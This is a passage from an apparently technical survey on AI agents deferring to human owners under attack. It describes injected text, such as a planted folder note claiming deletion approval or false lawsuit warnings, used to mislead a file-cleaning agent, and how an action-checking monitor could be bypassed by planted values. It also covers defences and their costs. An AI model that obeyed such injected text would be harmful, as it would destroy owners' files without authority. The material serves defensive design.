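| One-stage, CIFAR-10, robust | 75.6% | 52.0% | 68.7% |
| One-stage, DermaMNIST, ordinary | 83.4% | 30.8% | 27.1% |
| One-stage, DermaMNIST, robust | 81.8% | 71.1% | 80.7% |

On a dataset of house prices, the robust two-stage router and the ordinary router both had a typical error of 0.17 without an attack. Under attack, the robust router's error was at most 0.18, while the ordinary router's rose to as much as 0.41.

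Whether the lost accuracy is worth it depends on how common attacks are. On CIFAR-100, the robust router is 5.8 points worse on clean inputs and 32.6 points better under the attack that aims to cause errors, so its average accuracy is higher only if adversaries alter more than about 15% of inputs. The threshold is 22% for CIFAR-10 and 4% for DermaMNIST. Even a rare attack may justify the loss if the adversary can pick the decisions that matter most.

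The experts in these tests were trained networks or simulations, so the results don't show how people would respond. The one-stage study compares its method only with ordinary training, so some other form of adversarial training might work just as well.

### Text that changes the apparent objective

A limit on the size of a change makes sense for pixel values, but one short sentence can completely change what an agent takes its objective to be. Language agents read web pages, emails and documents written by people who have no right to instruct them, and hostile text in any of these can make an underdetermined objective look settled.

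For the old file in daily use, deleting beats asking a perfectly reliable owner once the probability of "delete old files" passes 97.5%. That probability starts at 70% and would pass the threshold if the agent read a sentence it considered 17 times as likely under "delete old files" as under "delete unused files". A note in the folder claiming that the owner has approved deleting everything over a year old could easily have that effect.

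If a stranger wrote the note, its wording doesn't depend on what the owner wants, so it is equally likely under both objectives and the probability should stay at 70%. The agent can reason this way only if it tracks who wrote each piece of text and whether that person may define the goal. In an office, the sources that may define the goal might include the owner and any policy documents the owner has named. Other text can still supply facts, such as which program created a file. In an earlier example, the agent could read project notes before asking. Those notes are useful evidence of the objective only if strangers can't edit them.

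Hostile text can also create false doubt about the objective. For example, an attacker could place a warning in every folder that some files may be evidence in a lawsuit, which adds a candidate objective that favours keeping everything. Under the unanimity rule, the agent then has to ask about every file it would otherwise delete, however implausible the warning. Under a rule based on the 95th percentile of the loss, the warning affects the agent's decisions only if the agent gives the new objective a probability of more than 5%.

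The agent shouldn't ignore every such warning, because some will be genuine. A reasonable policy is for the agent to ask its owner when outside text raises a doubt, but never to treat that text as the answer. An adversary can then waste the owner's time but can't use the text to authorise a deletion.

### Tracing an action to the user's request

The paper by She and colleagues that defined underspecified requests also describes ProvenanceGuard, a program that checks an agent's actions before they take effect. It skips tools that only read information. For the rest, it uses a language model to make three checks:

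1. The tool has to suit the step that the agent is trying to complete.
2. Each value that should come from the context, such as a recipient or an amount, has to be traceable to the user's request or to an earlier tool result. Text that the agent is supposed to compose, such as the body of an email, is exempt.
3. The context has to leave only one reasonable action. The model doesn't see the proposed action at this stage, so that it won't simply find reasons to approve it.

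If a check fails, the program blocks the action, and the agent can ask the user for confirmation or clarification. The baselines were a single prompt asking a model whether the action was misaligned and a single prompt covering all three checks. The results are averages over 11 language models. The Agent-SafetyBench tasks mostly involve incomplete requests, while WorkBench has a broader mix of office tasks.

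| Method | Bad runs missed, Agent-SafetyBench | Bad runs missed, WorkBench | Good runs stopped, Agent-SafetyBench | Successful runs stopped, WorkBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 44.3% | 32.4% | 10.9% | 31.2% |
| One prompt with all checks | 14.7% | 20.9% | 12.0% | 36.8% |
| ProvenanceGuard | 2.1% | 18.7% | 14.5% | 13.0% |

Most of the improvement on incomplete requests came from simply asking the model to trace the action. Separating the checks reduced the misses further and stopped far fewer successful runs on WorkBench. The 14.5% figure is imprecise because it comes from only 34 good runs. ProvenanceGuard also costs more, about 1.1 cents per case compared with 0.3 cents for the simple prompt.

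These tests contained no hostile text, and She and colleagues explicitly leave such attacks out of scope. The second check would probably need to change to resist them, because it accepts values from earlier tool results, including web pages the agent has opened. An account number that an adversary placed on such a page could therefore pass. The program also relies on the agent's plan, so if hostile text has already altered the plan, an action can match it and still be wrong. Recording who supplied each piece of evidence would help with both problems.

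### Defences and what they cost

A designer can put some deferral rules outside the model, where no text that the agent reads can switch them off. Suppose the agent would delete 600 of 1,000 files and keep the rest, and somebody opened 50 of those 600 in the past month. A rule that always requires approval for deleting recently opened files reduces coverage by at most five percentage points. The agent would need approval to delete the old file in daily use, even if it were certain about deleting it. The rule works only if the adversary can't edit the record of use. An adversary who can open files could still trigger needless questions.

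Requiring approval for every permanent deletion, however confident the agent is, protects against more attacks but cuts coverage to 40%. The designer could instead let the agent permanently delete up to 20 files a day without approval. If wrongly deleting a file causes a loss of at most 20, an attack can cause a loss of at most 400 a day. This limit doesn't reduce coverage, but clearing 600 files takes 30 days.

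A limit on questions protects the owner's attention. If the owner will answer ten questions a day and an adversary generates 90 of the 100 waiting, a random ten will include only one genuine question on average. If the agent may ask at most two questions per folder and the adversary controls one folder, at least eight of the ten questions are left for other folders. Files that the agent can't ask about must stay where they are, because if the agent used its own judgement after reaching the limit, an adversary could flood it with questions to make it act alone. Leaving them undecided doesn't change coverage, but the disk fills up in the meantime.

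Designers also need to test these defences against an *adaptive* adversary, who knows how the defence works and looks for a way round it. In the SelectiveNet experiment, the obvious target was the part of the network that decides when to abstain, and attacking it raised the error rate among accepted images to 7.72%. Attacking the classifier's ordinary confidence score raised it to 8.29%, so a designer who tested only the obvious attack would have underestimated the damage.

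A threshold that is safe under attack reduces coverage, although the testing itself doesn't. In Sournac and colleagues' tests, three of the best earlier methods could decide only 18% to 26% of attacked images on their own at a selective risk of 5%. The designer has to apply the same strict threshold to harmless inputs, because the agent can't distinguish them from altered ones. Passing an adversarial test also proves less than passing an ordinary one, because 299 failed attempts by one tester don't show that a better adversary would succeed less than 1% of the time.

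### Which guarantees survive

Published guarantees differ in how much they let an adversary choose:

| Guarantee | What an adversary may choose | What still has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| No mistakes when all candidate objectives agree | Every new input | The true objective is on the list and the training labels are correct |
| A fixed limit on "I don't know" answers | Every new input | The same, and the person's answers are correct |
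| The minimum over models | How the environment behaves | One model matches the person, and the recorded choices are really theirs |
| Avoiding catastrophe by asking a mentor | Every input, for some classes of policy | The mentor is reliable and similar inputs are similarly safe |
| Robust learning to defer | A small change to each input | The original inputs arrive at random and the training data are sound |
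| Binomial bounds and conformal methods | Nothing | Calibration and new decisions come from the same source |
| Ordinary consistent losses for deferral | Nothing | New inputs resemble the training data |

An adversary who sends only disputed files can reduce the unanimity rule's coverage to zero without causing any mistakes. But if the list of candidates is finite and every answer is correct, the KWIK limit on questions means the adversary will eventually run out of disputed files. This protection disappears if hostile text can keep adding candidates to the list.

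The method for correcting experts' answers in *A Query Is Not a Commitment* does not account for adversaries. Montreuil and colleagues assume that a fixed model describes the best correction for each expert. An expert who answered honestly until a valuable decision came up would break this assumption.

A designer can adapt conformal prediction to limited tampering with the calibration set. With 999 files and a permitted error rate of 10%, the threshold is the 900th-lowest score. If an adversary may have altered up to 20 files, using the 920th-lowest score restores the guarantee, because 20 changes can't push the original 900th score above it. The agent then asks about as often as if the designer had permitted only 8% errors. The higher threshold doesn't help if the adversary also chooses the new files.

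None of these guarantees covers an adversary who can answer as the owner. Under the unanimity rule, a single false answer can eliminate the true objective, and the agent may then find no disagreement and stop asking. For permanent deletions, the designer could require a second person to confirm. If an adversary could fake each person's approval 1% of the time, independently, they could fake both only 0.01% of the time. Requiring both approvals takes two people's time for each deletion, and the extra protection is lost if one stolen account can approve for both.
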